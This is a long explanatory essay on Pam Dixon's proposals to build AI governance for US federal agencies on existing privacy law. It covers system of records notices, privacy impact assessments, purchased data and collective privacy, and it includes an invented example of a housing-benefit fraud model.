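# Pam Dixon on building AI governance from privacy and data protection law

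## Pam Dixon and the Fair Information Practices

Pam Dixon is the founder and executive director of the World Privacy Forum, a non-partisan US public interest research group that works on identity systems, health data and AI. She has written on personal data and its governance for more than twenty years. The Indian Supreme Court cited her study of Aadhaar, India's national biometric ID system, in its Aadhaar ruling. She belonged to the expert group that drafted the 2019 AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy democracies, according to her profile on the OECD's AI site, *Pam Dixon*. She later joined OECD expert groups on AI risk and accountability, AI incidents and AI futures. In 2022 she was leading the AI work of CSISAC, the group that brings civil society organisations into OECD discussions, according to an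 OECD event biography, also titled *Pam Dixon*. A newer biography at the Federalist Society lists her as chair of the civil society work in the OECD's AI Working Party.

Dixon has argued to US agencies that rules for AI should use the privacy duties those agencies already have. Most of these duties descend from the Fair Information Practices, a short set of principles from the 1970s. Europeans call the field "data protection". *Don't fear privacy protection* (1998), a Route Fifty column for government technology staff, recommends that term as more precise, because Americans also use "privacy" for matters such as child rearing, abortion and self-incrimination. Data protection law in the European sense applies the principles to personal data across the whole economy, and the United States has never had a federal law of that kind.

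### From the 1973 report to the GDPR

In July 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *A Review of the Fair Information Principles* recounts that the committee wanted the benefits of computerised records to be accompanied by safeguards, and it proposed five. No organisation should keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret. People should be able to find out what a record holds about them and how the organisation uses it. They should be able to prevent information given for one purpose from being used for another without their consent, and to correct errors in their records. Organisations that hold the records must make sure the data are reliable for their intended use and take reasonable precautions against misuse. The committee allowed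 an exception only when the individual's interest or a paramount interest of society clearly called for it and a law specifically provided for it.

The American Law Institute (2024), in a chart comparing privacy frameworks, treats this code as the first articulation of the principles. Congress drew on it to write the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs how federal agencies handle records about individuals. Sweden enacted a law with many of the same principles at about the time the HEW committee was working, so the claim by Route Fifty's columnist that the Act was the world's first fair information practice law is open to dispute.

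The OECD expanded the five principles to eight in its privacy guidelines of 1980, which the member countries, the United States among them, adopted by consensus. Dixon, in *A Brief Introduction to Fair Information Practices*, reproduces them in full. In short form they are:

- Collection limitation: set limits on what you collect, and obtain it lawfully, fairly and, where appropriate, with the person's knowledge or consent.
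- Data quality: keep data relevant to their purpose and, as far as that purpose needs, accurate, complete and current.
- Purpose specification: state the purpose no later than the moment of collection, and keep later uses compatible with it.
- Use limitation: do not disclose or use data for anything else unless the person consents or the law authorises it.
- Security safeguards: take reasonable steps against loss, unauthorised access and misuse.
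- Openness: let people learn easily that the data exist, what they are for and who controls them.
- Individual participation: let people ask whether you hold data about them, see the data, challenge them and have errors corrected or erased.
- Accountability: the data controller, meaning the party that decides what happens to the data, answers for complying with the other seven.

European countries were by then writing the principles into general laws. The European Union adopted a directive in 1995 and replaced it with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which it enacted in 2016 and began to enforce in 2018. The GDPR includes provisions that apply to companies outside Europe. Its list of principles includes purpose limitation, accuracy, security and accountability, in language close to the OECD's. Gellman (2025), in the history *Fair Information Practices*, finds that international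 convergence around the principles has held since the late 1970s.

Versions of the Fair Information Practices differ more than they appear to. In *Fair Information Practice Principles*, a text from the late 1990s, the US Federal Trade Commission reduced the various codes to five core principles: notice, choice, access, security and enforcement. A company could satisfy that version while collecting almost anything, as long as it told people and gave them a choice. The OECD version is much more demanding, because it limits collection itself and ties later use to the original purpose. Anyone who proposes to govern AI by the Fair Information Practices therefore has to say which version they mean.

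### How US privacy law is arranged

The Privacy Act binds federal agencies, but not state governments or companies in general. Congress has legislated for the private sector one field at a time and has passed no general privacy law for business. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers credit files, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 covers medical records held by providers and insurers, and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 covers data that websites gather from young children.

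States have filled part of the gap. Five comprehensive state privacy laws took effect in January 2025, and others were due later that year, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report. Their coverage is uneven. Florida's law leaves out businesses with less than $1 billion in gross annual revenue, and Washington has a health information law that some lawyers regard as effectively comprehensive, according to *Synthesizing US state privacy law* (2025), a briefing from IAPP, the privacy profession's main association. As a result, the same diagnosis can fall under three different sets of rules in a hospital file, in a veterans' benefits claim and on a shopping site, where there may be hardly any rules.

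Dixon's proposals to the government concern the federal part of this arrangement, and they use four of its terms.

Personally identifiable information, or PII, is information that identifies a particular person or that someone can link to one. A Social Security number is PII, and so is a licence plate number if the agency holding it can look up the owner.

A system of records notice, or SORN, is the public notice in which an agency describes a set of records it keeps about individuals. For example, a housing agency that keeps files on applicants for rent assistance must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The agency must describe whose records it keeps, the categories of sources they come from and who may receive them, and it must invite comments. This requirement puts the 1973 rule against secret systems into practice.

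A routine use is a category of disclosure outside the agency that the agency can allow by publishing it in such a notice. The housing agency might publish one that lets it send applicants' incomes to a state welfare office. The HEW committee had wanted individuals to consent before their information was used for a new purpose. Under the Act, an agency can instead publish a notice of a use compatible with the original purpose. In comments that Dixon signed, World Privacy Forum (2024) called the statutory standard broad and vague and said it rarely stops an agency from disclosing what it wants to.

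A privacy impact assessment, or PIA, is an agency's written analysis of the privacy risks of a system that handles PII. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires agencies to carry one out before they develop or buy information technology that collects, maintains or disseminates PII, and before they begin certain new collections of information. Dixon's example of a good PIA is the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives' 2022 assessment of body-worn cameras, which she found thorough and informative on a very controversial subject. Many agencies fall well short of that. In The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *OMB Privacy Impact Assessment Comment* (2024), civil rights groups told the government that agencies often skip the assessment or write it long after the deadline.

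### Dixon's thesis and the texts behind it

The strongest case for starting from these duties is that an AI system that helps an agency decide about people runs on records about people. The agency already has to tell the public about such records, take comments on them and assess the risks before it buys the technology, whatever the technology is. Writing the notice also helps the agency, because officials have to think through what they are doing with the data before they can describe it. Privacy offices already know how to use these channels. The White House could add much of what is missing, such as a line stating whether a system uses AI, by instructing agencies to do so, without waiting for Congress. A separate set of AI paperwork, on this argument, would duplicate all this and leave the older duties neglected.

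Dixon made most of these points in two filings to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies. The first, World Privacy Forum (2023), is dated December 3, 2023 and responds to a draft memorandum on agencies' use of AI. The second is dated March 29, 2024, the day after OMB issued the final memorandum. It responds to OMB's *Request for Information* (2024) on how privacy impact assessments could better address privacy risks that AI makes worse. Both the memorandum and the request grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and OMB replaced the memorandum that April, so the filings are now more a statement of method than advice on a current proposal.

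The first part of each filing is headed "Use Existing Privacy Requirements to Assist with New AI Obligations". As "Assist" suggests, Dixon was offering privacy law only as a starting point, for uses of AI that involve personal data. She wrote in 2023 that many AI activities involve no privacy matters at all, and in both filings that much of the existing privacy framework is decades behind current technology. In 2024 she added that PIAs in their current form would not be enough, and asked for guidance on the automated tools that developers use to test AI systems for privacy and bias.

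Neither filing mentions the Fair Information Practices by name. Dixon relied on the Privacy Act, which embodies the principles, and the E-Government Act. She most praised the duty to publish notices, a feature of American law that, she observed, countries with more advanced and comprehensive privacy laws have mostly abandoned. The filings are not a plan for governing AI through data protection law in the European sense.

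Dixon champions the principles by name in an introduction to them that does not mention AI. She posted it in June 2006 and updated it in December 2007, after large data breaches at the data broker ChoicePoint and the Department of Veterans Affairs and the disclosure of surveillance by the National Security Agency. She called for the principles' "unambiguous, even-handed application" and predicted that applying the eight OECD principles consistently would make a remarkable difference to people's lives. Her position on AI fits that view well, but the link is an inference from her work as a whole, and she did not state it to OMB.

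Her more recent public appearances link privacy and AI more closely. In an interview for the podcast *Easy Prey*, she traced modern privacy frameworks back to the HEW committee and also discussed large language models, as described in the show notes in Play Podcasts' *privacy is dead*. According to the notes, she also warned that AI ecosystems are still forming and that policymakers should observe them carefully before rushing to regulate. On January 30, 2025, she took questions for an hour from Matt King of Washington State's Office of Privacy and Data Protection in a session titled "Modern Privacy in an AI Era". World Privacy Forum's *WPF Executive Director Pam Dixon to give talk about Modern Privacy* advertised the topics as her organisation's tables of privacy laws around the world, her OECD work and the organisation's research on tools for AI governance. The emphasis on "core privacy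 principles" for new technologies came from the host, which made it a theme of the whole week, according to WaTech's *Data Privacy Week 2025* (2025).

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2023) proposed the same method two months before Dixon's first filing. It urged OMB to add AI requirements to its PIA guidance, arguing that AI systems process personal data and raise the concerns that PIAs exist to address. Two privacy groups choosing the same statute is some evidence that the idea is practical, though both are on the same side of the debate.

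Ignacio Cofone, a professor of AI law at Oxford, raises a more basic objection. In *AI and Human Rights*, an Institute for Ethics in AI podcast about his book *The Privacy Fallacy*, he argues that privacy laws built on consent are ill-suited to an economy driven by AI, that harms from data are often relational rather than individual, and that law should focus more on how organisations use data than on how they collect it. The point about consent has limited force against Dixon's approach, because only two of the eight OECD principles mention consent and an agency owes the public a SORN or a PIA whether or not anyone has consented. The point about relational harm is harder to answer, because the right to see and correct one's own record is little help to someone assessed by a model using data about other people. Dixon recognised this difficulty in the 2024 filing, where she told OMB that its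 focus on individual consent was appropriate but left out collective consent, which matters to Indigenous peoples who treat privacy as belonging to a group.

Some of the work that readers attribute to Dixon is joint work or someone else's. She signed both OMB filings on behalf of the World Privacy Forum, as its executive director, and she is the sole author of the introduction to the principles and of the Aadhaar study. She wrote *The Scoring of America* (2014), on the scores that companies compute about consumers, with Robert Gellman, the privacy specialist whose history of the principles appears above. Kate Kaye, the World Privacy Forum's deputy director, wrote *Risky Analysis* (2023), a study of AI governance tools, with Dixon, and Gellman edited it. Gellman alone wrote *From the Filing Cabinet to the Cloud* (2021), a proposal to rewrite the whole Privacy Act, with the World Privacy Forum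 as administrative sponsor. Dixon quoted a long passage of it in both filings and referred OMB to its pages on PIAs, so many of the detailed fixes she recommends came from him.

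## Using existing privacy law to hold AI users accountable

In her two OMB filings, Dixon addressed AI use by federal agencies and their contractors and data vendors. She started from the Privacy Act because its notices inform the public and make agencies think through their own data processing. She thought the second effect was especially valuable when an agency is deciding whether to adopt a new technology.

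### The proposals for notices and PIAs

The World Privacy Forum filing of December 2023 asked OMB to fold AI into the existing duties but left most of the detail open. The World Privacy Forum filing of March 2024 contained five specific requests. Under them, an agency would have to:

- list AI among the sources of information in its SORNs;
- state in every PIA whether or not AI processes the PII, including AI that a contractor or data vendor runs;
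- revise an existing PIA before adding any new use of AI to the activity;
- state in every SORN whether or not the processing involves AI;
- amend the SORN if it adds AI later, so that the public can comment.

Under the first request, agencies would list AI as a source, though a model is not a source in the way that a bank or an employer is. When an agency puts a model's score in someone's file, it adds information about that person that no bank or employer supplied. The listing would tell people that such information exists. The "whether or not" wording also matters, because readers currently cannot tell whether a notice that doesn't mention AI means that the agency uses none or that nobody checked. Officials who had to state that their agency uses no AI would first have to ask the contractors.

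The wording on sources comes from Gellman's *From the Filing Cabinet to the Cloud*. His 2021 draft would make an agency disclose every commercial, governmental or other source that it routinely reviews, consults or uses. An agency would have to disclose that it buys credit records, or that its staff routinely look people up on search engines. Gellman thought disclosure was even more important when an agency consults information without keeping a copy. He finished the draft before the current wave of interest in AI, and it was Dixon who applied it to AI.

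Dixon also asked OMB to examine computer matching more closely. In computer matching, agencies compare sets of records to find, for example, people who draw a benefit while earning a federal salary. She worried that existing disclosures about matching have so little detail that they can hide the use of AI, and that people flagged by a match may not know that the criteria were biased or unfit for the purpose. At a minimum, she wanted agencies to disclose and vet any AI component. She suggested that the Federal Privacy Council, a forum of agency privacy officials led by OMB, could vet systems that several agencies share.

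The Privacy Act lets staff see their agency's records if they need them for their duties, and Dixon believed that this requirement imposes no barrier in practice. She also wanted agencies to publish, and take comments on, any internal use of AI that affects a person's rights, benefits or privileges, much as they now publish routine uses for outside disclosures.

None of this needs a new statute. OMB already writes the instructions that agencies follow for SORNs and PIAs, and Dixon argued that Gellman's language would work as well in an OMB memorandum as in a law. Congress would have to act only for larger changes, such as a complete rewrite of the Privacy Act or the independent privacy agency that she also favours. OMB can make changes quickly, but a later administration can reverse them just as quickly.

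### An invented example: a fraud score for housing benefit

Suppose a federal agency pays housing benefit to 500,000 households and already has a SORN and a PIA for its claims files. It now buys a fraud-scoring model from a vendor. The vendor receives each claimant's file, combines it with purchased commercial data and returns a score from 0 to 100. If a claim scores above 80, the agency suspends payment and sends the file to an investigator.

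Some of the agency's current duties come from OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which replaced the memorandum Dixon commented on. The new memorandum requires most agencies to list their uses of AI at least once a year and post a public version of the list.

| Step | What the agency must publish now | What Dixon's proposals would add |
|---|---|---|
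| Buying the model | A PIA, or an update of the old one if the change alters the privacy risks | A revised PIA before the AI goes in, with a statement that a vendor's AI scores claimants |
| Sending files to the vendor | Usually a routine use that covers the disclosure, often in broad terms | A specific statement that the disclosure feeds an AI system |
| Putting scores in claimants' files | A SORN that covers the new records and their categories of sources | AI as a named source, and the kinds of commercial data behind the score |
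| Suspending payments | An entry in the public list of AI uses | A published description of this internal use, open to comment |
| Running the model for years | Updates to the list, and to the PIA if risks change | Regular reassessment, with a SORN amendment for each new use of AI |

The agency has other duties that it can carry out in private. OMB presumes that AI for detecting benefit fraud is "high-impact", meaning that its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The agency must therefore test the model and write an AI impact assessment before using it. Someone inside the agency who did not work on the model must review the assessment, but the memorandum does not require the agency to publish it. A claimant could learn from the public list that the agency uses a fraud model and still find no mention of it in the notice that describes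 their file. Dixon's proposals would correct that omission at little cost.

The notice proposals would do less for a claimant whose payment has already stopped. That person needs the case reviewed, and the right to a timely human review and an appeal, "when appropriate", comes from the 2025 memorandum. The proposals also depend on PII being transferred. If the vendor supplied only a list of the types of household most likely to commit fraud, the Privacy Act duties might not apply, as Dixon warned.

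### Assessment as a continuing process

Following Gellman, Dixon wanted a PIA process rather than a single assessment of fixed size. Some systems need long consultation and regular review, while others carry so little risk that a short assessment is enough. She would let responsible officials decide how much assessment each system needs, perhaps under standards from OMB.

Dixon gave data drift as an example of why one assessment is not enough. Drift occurs when the data a model processes in use come to differ from the data it was trained on. She cited researchers at the Food and Drug Administration who warned that drift in clinical devices can endanger patients. In the invented agency, the model might have been trained on claims by tenants with one steady employer. As more tenants take on irregular work, it could begin to flag honest people whose income varies. The PIA from the year of purchase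 would still describe the training data correctly, but it would not show that the scores had become inaccurate. OMB's 2025 memorandum partly addresses this concern by requiring agencies to monitor high-impact AI for changes in the system, its context or its data.

Dixon also wanted the agency's privacy officer and AI officer to identify where their assessments overlap and work together on the important ones. This may be hard in practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined 24 large agencies for *Federal Agency Privacy Programs* in 2022 and found that half had made their chief information officer or a deputy the senior official for privacy. OMB now allows agencies to give the AI post to the chief information officer as well. When one person holds both jobs, the roles are formally coordinated, but no separate official advocates for privacy.

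For major projects, Dixon proposed that agencies name the groups most likely to be affected and meet them as early as possible. She guessed that no more than a dozen assessments a year across the government would justify such a meeting. The request is modest, and meeting early would let outsiders comment while they can still influence the design.

### Checking the tools that check the AI

An agency needs software and other methods to test a large AI system for bias or privacy, because it cannot do so by reading documents. The World Privacy Forum calls these methods AI governance tools, and faulty ones produce unreliable results. Dixon asked OMB to require validation of these tools and documentation of who made and financed them, how they performed in tests and where people should not use them.

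The evidence for this request comes from Kaye and Dixon (2023). *Risky Analysis* reviewed 18 tools published by governments and international bodies, and found that 7 mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures that Kaye and Dixon judged problematic based on the scholarly literature. The sample is small, and tools that only mention a measure count the same as those that apply it, so the figure should not be read as a failure rate.

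One of the three measures is the four-fifths rule, which comes from US hiring guidelines of 1978. It compares each group's selection rate with the highest rate for any group, and a ratio below 80% counts as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants, the ratio is 35 to 50, or 70%, and the employer fails the test. If it hires 42 women instead, the ratio is 84% and it passes. Under the guidelines, a gap too small to fail the test can still be unlawful, and a larger gap can be lawful. In June 2023 the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job discrimination law, described the rule as only a check at the start of an investigation.

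Developers have nevertheless written the 80% threshold into general fairness software, and people use it far beyond hiring. The invented fraud model shows how this can mislead. Suppose it flags 2% of claimants in one group and 6% in another. A tool that treats "not flagged" as the favourable outcome compares 94% with 98%, gets a ratio of about 96% and passes the model, even though people in the second group face investigation three times as often.

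The other two measures, SHAP and LIME, are methods for explaining why a model gave a particular output. LIME relies on random samples around the case it is explaining, so running it twice can produce different reasons for the same decision. SHAP assigns each input a share of the credit for the output. The 2023 filing cited a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP could not accurately describe what its values represented.

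Testing these tools has since become more prominent in Dixon's federal advocacy. In March 2025 she signed the comments of the World Privacy Forum (2025) on the Trump administration's planned AI Action Plan, which the White House published that July. The comments set out four priorities: support for the AI safety consortium at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, research on AI governance tools, a way to test those tools, and voluntary standards for medical devices that use AI. Privacy legislation was not among them, which suggests that she sees privacy notices as only one part of accountability. The omission does not mean that she had given up on privacy legislation, since the government had asked for priorities in AI policy.

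### How well the existing duties work

Dixon's account of the system she wants to build on is discouraging. She found the PIA rules decades out of date and reported that most Privacy Act notices receive little or no public response. When the World Privacy Forum comments, often on routine uses that it considers far too broad, agencies "typically pay no attention". She described OMB's oversight of the Act as haphazard. If agencies ignore the comments they receive now, adding a line about AI will let people comment on AI but won't make agencies consider what they say.

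The timing of PIAs is an even greater problem. In the GAO survey, only 6 of the 24 agencies reported that they always began PIAs early enough to affect a system's design, and the other 18 reported that they sometimes did. Thirteen agencies could not always count on knowing about every system that needed a PIA, and 13 could not always hold staff accountable for starting one on time. The agencies reported this themselves, and they had little reason to make themselves look worse than they were. Requiring every PIA to mention AI would not help with systems that the privacy office doesn't know about.

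EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024) cited the survey and added cases from EPIC's own litigation and research. In a case it called egregious, Immigration and Customs Enforcement monitored immigrants for nearly 20 years, with ankle trackers and later facial recognition apps, without a PIA for the programme. The agency claimed that the notice and PIA for an older database covered the programme. Dixon's request that agencies revise a PIA before adding AI is aimed at this kind of evasion, but she proposed no penalty for agencies that fail to do so. EPIC wanted OMB to make clear that an agency cannot switch on a system without a PIA. EPIC also reported that courts have generally denied it standing to force an agency to carry out a PIA, so outside groups cannot be relied on to enforce the rule.

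EPIC and Dixon also differ on whether agencies should have to name their vendors. Gellman's wording would sometimes let an agency disclose only a category, such as "credit bureau", if the supplier might change. EPIC wanted agencies to give the name, because the accuracy and security of surveillance products vary widely between vendors. EPIC has the better argument for AI systems, because knowing that an unnamed vendor's model produced a score doesn't help anyone find out whether the model works.

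Dixon argued that OMB can fix these weaknesses. She proposed regular updates to the guidance, a central web page for important assessments and public recognition for the best PIAs. GAO's findings give her some support. Of the 24 agencies, 20 found PIAs generally beneficial for system design and 22 found them generally beneficial for managing privacy risks. Several experts GAO consulted said their top priority for improving PIAs would be to force early discussions, which is close to what Dixon asked for.

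In the same survey, GAO found that the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, which must by law have a chief privacy officer, had generally comprehensive policies on privacy compliance and coordination. Those policies and the senior official did not prevent Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which is part of Homeland Security, from conducting nearly two decades of monitoring without a PIA.

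### What OMB did

In 2023, Dixon commented on a draft of OMB's memorandum *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The final version set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Its April 2025 replacement emphasizes faster adoption and less bureaucracy, but Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* found the two memoranda's guidance similar. Both are what *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article, calls "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into structures and procedures that an agency can follow.

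In line with Dixon's preference, the 2025 memorandum directs agencies to use existing tools and processes wherever possible. It also puts privacy officials on the boards that oversee AI in the larger agencies. But it does not adopt her requests for statements about AI in every SORN and PIA. An AI impact assessment should refer to a PIA "if relevant", and the memorandum still cites OMB's 2003 guidance for the rules on PIAs. Its definition of AI risk expressly excludes risks to the privacy of data used to train a model or given to it as input. Those risks therefore fall under the general privacy rules, where Dixon wanted to begin, but OMB had not updated those rules.

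GAO reached a similar view in March 2026. It found that, as of that January, OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that an expert panel had identified in the government's use of AI. GAO said the guidance lacked AI-specific considerations for PIAs, including how to inform the public about the use of PII in AI. It recommended that OMB add them, ExecutiveGov reported. Dixon had asked for much the same two years earlier. In April 2026, a Department of Agriculture page, APHIS's *Privacy Act Resources*, still listed the 2003 guidance. It is unclear whether OMB has revised it since then.

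Under the 2025 memorandum, an agency must stop using a high-impact AI system that does not meet the minimum practices, unless it has a waiver or the system is a limited pilot. The PIA requirement has no equivalent rule. OMB could add completing and publishing a PIA to the minimum practices without going to Congress. A missing PIA would then be a reason to shut the system down, which is close to what EPIC asked for and goes further than either of Dixon's filings.

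## Personal data in AI training and use

Developers use personal data to train AI models, and later someone runs the finished model on data about a particular person. King and Meinhardt (2024), in *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, a white paper from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, distinguish data subjects, whose data went into the training set, from model subjects, whom the model is used to judge. For example, a fraud model trained on former tenants' claims may score only applicants whose data was not in the training set.

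Dixon gave her views on both groups mainly in her answers to two of OMB's 2024 questions, one on privacy risks in AI and one on data that agencies buy. She added to those views the same year in a filing to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards.

### Training on government files and on the web

In the World Privacy Forum's March 2024 filing, Dixon warned that agencies may rely on vague routine uses to pass PII to someone else's AI project. Suppose the invented housing agency has a routine use that lets it share claims files with contractors and other agencies to prevent fraud. That wording could plausibly cover sending all 500,000 files to another agency training its own model, or to a company that will later sell the model, without anyone who reads the notice knowing. Dixon wanted agencies to name every AI-related disclosure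 specifically. She also pointed out that existing rules do not expressly require agencies to reveal when they give information to data brokers, the companies that trade in personal data.

Dixon proposed notifying the public before a data transfer happens. This timing matters a great deal for AI training, because removing a person's data from a trained model is hard. King and Meinhardt report that models can memorise personal data and reveal it to other users. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete whole models in a few cases where it argued that they had used customers' data without consent. Stanford researchers have developed a way to delete data approximately without retraining the model, but King and Meinhardt call its practical value an open question.

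Dixon asked OMB for precise disclosure but did not ask it to forbid training on benefit files. Under her proposal, an agency could still train on them after publishing a notice. The OECD's use limitation principle, which requires consent or legal authority, is stricter.

Much other training data comes from scraping, the automated copying of web pages in bulk. Dixon made a narrow recommendation about scraping in the World Privacy Forum's filing to NIST. She asked for an analysis of local data protection law before any work on AI standards begins in developing countries, and wrote that a standards process should not facilitate scraping for AI where that law prohibits it. Many developing countries had recently passed laws similar to the GDPR, and her earlier research with the Center for Global Development had found that poorer countries too often adopted standards made by rich ones. Her rule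 would protect people only as far as their own country's law does. It would add very little in the United States, which has no general federal privacy law.

### AI inside an agency

An agency that runs its own files through its own model needs no routine use. It only has to meet the internal "need for the record" test, which Dixon considered no barrier. She did not take up that test because she thought the problem was too large for the filing. Instead, she wanted agencies to describe the AI activity publicly, both in the SORN for the files that feed it and in the SORN for the activity itself. Claimants could then find out that a fraud unit's model uses their housing files, and people the unit flags could trace where the data came from.

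Dixon's proposal would cover more than OMB's 2025 category of high-impact AI. A model used only to set the order in which staff read claims might fall outside OMB's category, because its output is not a principal basis for the decision, but her proposal would cover it if the resulting delay affected someone's benefits.

Dixon told NIST that measures meant to make AI content more trustworthy can expose personal data. Labels that record a photograph's origin could include the photographer's name, the time and the map coordinates, and later edits could add other people's names. Such labels could endanger victims of violence or journalists working under a repressive government. She also supported NIST's omission of retrieval, a detection method in which an AI company stores its model's responses to check later whether a text came from the model. The stored responses would include answers to people's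 private questions. She wanted NIST to test such techniques for privacy before anyone adopted them as standards.

### Data that agencies buy

OMB had asked how agencies should handle commercially available information, meaning data about people that they buy or obtain from private companies. Dixon proposed five safeguards for these purchases:

- People must have opted in to the collection, and confirmed it a second time, after a prominent notice.
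- The data must carry the date of collection.
- Independent tests must show that the data are accurate, with a floor of at least 98 percent.
- Someone must check for events that have corrupted the data, such as identity theft.
- People must be able to opt out, and to object to data that are old, inaccurate or discriminatory.

Dixon does not specify whether the 98 percent accuracy floor applies to each record or to each field within a record. In a file of one million records, one per person, a per-record floor allows up to 20,000 wrong records. Suppose instead that the floor applies per field, and that each record has five fields, each 98 percent accurate, with independent errors. The chance that all five are right is 0.98^5, or about 90.4 percent, so about 96,000 people have at least one error in their records, almost five times as many as under the per-record floor.

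Real errors often occur together. An identity thief may corrupt someone's address, debts and employment history at once. If all the errors in the example fell on the same people, only 2 percent of the records would be affected, but every field for those 20,000 people would be wrong. Both versions of the file would pass a test requiring 98 percent accuracy in each field. The separate check for corrupted data is therefore important, because average accuracy doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated in the same people's records.

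The opt-in condition would probably have the largest effect. Data brokers mostly collect data about people they don't deal with directly, so few of their records could meet it. King and Meinhardt cite an industry estimate that about 70 percent of users refused tracking once Apple made iPhone apps ask for permission. If people refused brokers at the same rate, agencies would lose most of the data, and the remainder might not represent the population. Dixon called these conditions procurement safeguards, but this one comes close to a ban on buying from brokers.

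OMB's 2003 guidance also has a gap that AI could widen. An agency needs a PIA when it systematically adds purchased databases to its systems, but not when staff query such a source "on an ad hoc basis". An agency whose AI tool looks people up one at a time in a vendor's database could claim that it only makes ad hoc queries. Dixon asks that agencies disclose the sources they routinely consult, even if they keep no copy, and this would make the tool's use of the database public.

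The Office of Management and Budget (2024) opened a separate inquiry that October into how agencies handle the personally identifiable information they buy. The World Privacy Forum responded with similar advice, asking for better privacy impact assessments and for system of records notices to name commercially available information as a source. The inquiry was part of the work under President Biden's AI order, which was revoked five weeks after the comment period closed.

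### Can rules about identifiable data govern AI?

System of records notices and privacy impact assessments apply only where there is personally identifiable information. King and Meinhardt argue that laws based on the Fair Information Practices, including the GDPR, are not enough to protect privacy against AI. The 1973 committee that proposed those practices wrote about record-keeping by organisations that people knew they were dealing with, and it assumed that the state had a legitimate need for data. When lawmakers applied the same principles to companies, collection became the default and individuals had to find out about it and object. Few people can do that with hundreds of companies, and nobody can object to a scraper they have never heard of. Regulators also struggle to enforce limits on collection, because there is no agreed measure of how much data is too much.

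Some of this criticism does not apply to Dixon's proposals. King and Meinhardt are mainly concerned with companies, and they accept that governments have good reasons to collect data without consent for taxes, the census and public benefits. But like Cofone, they point out that a model can harm people whose data it never contained, which is a much greater problem for Dixon.

King and Meinhardt propose three changes. They would make collection opt-in and let software communicate each person's preferences, since asking on every website has produced only annoying cookie banners. They would require developers to document where training data came from and whether people consented, though they consider methods for documenting datasets too immature for lawmakers to prescribe a particular one. They would also create data intermediaries, regulated bodies that negotiate over data on behalf of their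 members. Dixon's conditions for purchased data and her demand for named sources partly address the first two proposals, but her filings propose nothing like the intermediaries.

Dixon agrees that identifiability is a poor boundary. She told OMB that analysts can now use cleaned and aggregated data to predict a person's actions, risks and economic future. She gave the example of a company that analyses personally identifiable information but gives an agency only a list of the classes of people most likely to commit fraud. The agency may then treat everyone in those classes differently without having to give the public a Privacy Act notice.

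Her specific remedy was disclosure whenever anyone uses PII at any stage of the process. This would cover the company in her example, provided the agency asked how the company had produced the list. It would not cover a model built entirely from neighbourhood statistics, though she said such data can be enough to harm people. She also recommended safeguards for purchased aggregate data but did not say what they should be. A rule triggered by the decision would work better for such data. OMB's high-impact category already works this way and applies whether or not the data identify anyone. Privacy notices are a workable base for AI that runs on personal records, but a decision-based rule is needed as well.

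### Collective privacy

Consent raises a similar problem. If a member of a small tribe gives her DNA to a research database, the data also reveal something about her relatives and the tribe. She can consent for herself, but it is much less clear that she can consent for them.

Dixon's examples come from Indigenous peoples who already have ways to govern data about them as a group. First Nations in Canada use the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) to govern how others may collect and use their data. A New Zealand government guide to assessing algorithms, published in December 2023, describes Māori data as collectively owned and tells officials to balance individuals' privacy rights against the group's. Dixon also cited the legal scholar Rebecca Tsosie, who argues that tribal governments in the United States have the authority to pass their own privacy laws and so help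 define what counts as tribal data. She urged OMB to consult tribal leaders and NIST to study New Zealand's approach.

These approaches also avoid the problem of deciding whether data identifies someone. United Nations (2025) defines Indigenous data as information that is about or from Indigenous peoples or that "may affect" them. Statistics about a tribe's health would count even if they identified nobody.

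Dixon has since developed the idea in academic work. The Privacy Law Scholars Conference accepted her paper on collective privacy for its May 2024 meeting, and only attendees could download it, according to World Privacy Forum's *WPF paper on collective privacy accepted to Privacy Law Scholar’s Conference*. She presented another in May 2026. According to its abstract, in the programme of the Privacy Law Scholars Conference (2026), privacy law governs individuals while AI systems also harm groups and create new ones, and the paper proposes a governance structure for collective interests. This argument goes further than her request to OMB for consultation, and in making it she concedes that the problem lies partly in the design of privacy law, not only in its age.

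It is unclear how far the Indigenous examples apply to other groups. A First Nation has a government that can grant or refuse consent, but a model may group people because they rent, have moved twice and shop at discount stores. Those people have no such government and do not know that they form a group. An intermediary could bargain for people who had joined it, but would do little for those who did not know they had anything to bargain over. For such groups, limits on what agencies and companies may do with a prediction look more practical than collective consent.

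### Scraping and the European regulators

The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog go furthest in arguing that AI training conflicts with privacy law. In *The Great Scrape* (2025), they argue that scraping personal data violates nearly all the main privacy principles. Scrapers give no notice, ask for no consent, state no purpose and set no limit on how much they take or how long they keep it. The usual defence is that the data are public, and many state privacy laws exempt publicly available data. They respond that people who post something for one audience do not expect a company to collect all their posts and analyse them.

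But they do not want a ban, because search engines, journalists and researchers also scrape. They would require a legitimate basis for scraping, judged mainly by whether the scraping serves the public interest, and would make websites protect their users' data from scrapers as a matter of security. Their argument partly supports Dixon. The old principles identify what is wrong with indiscriminate scraping, but applied strictly they would also prohibit scraping that most people want. A test of public interest has to come from outside those principles.

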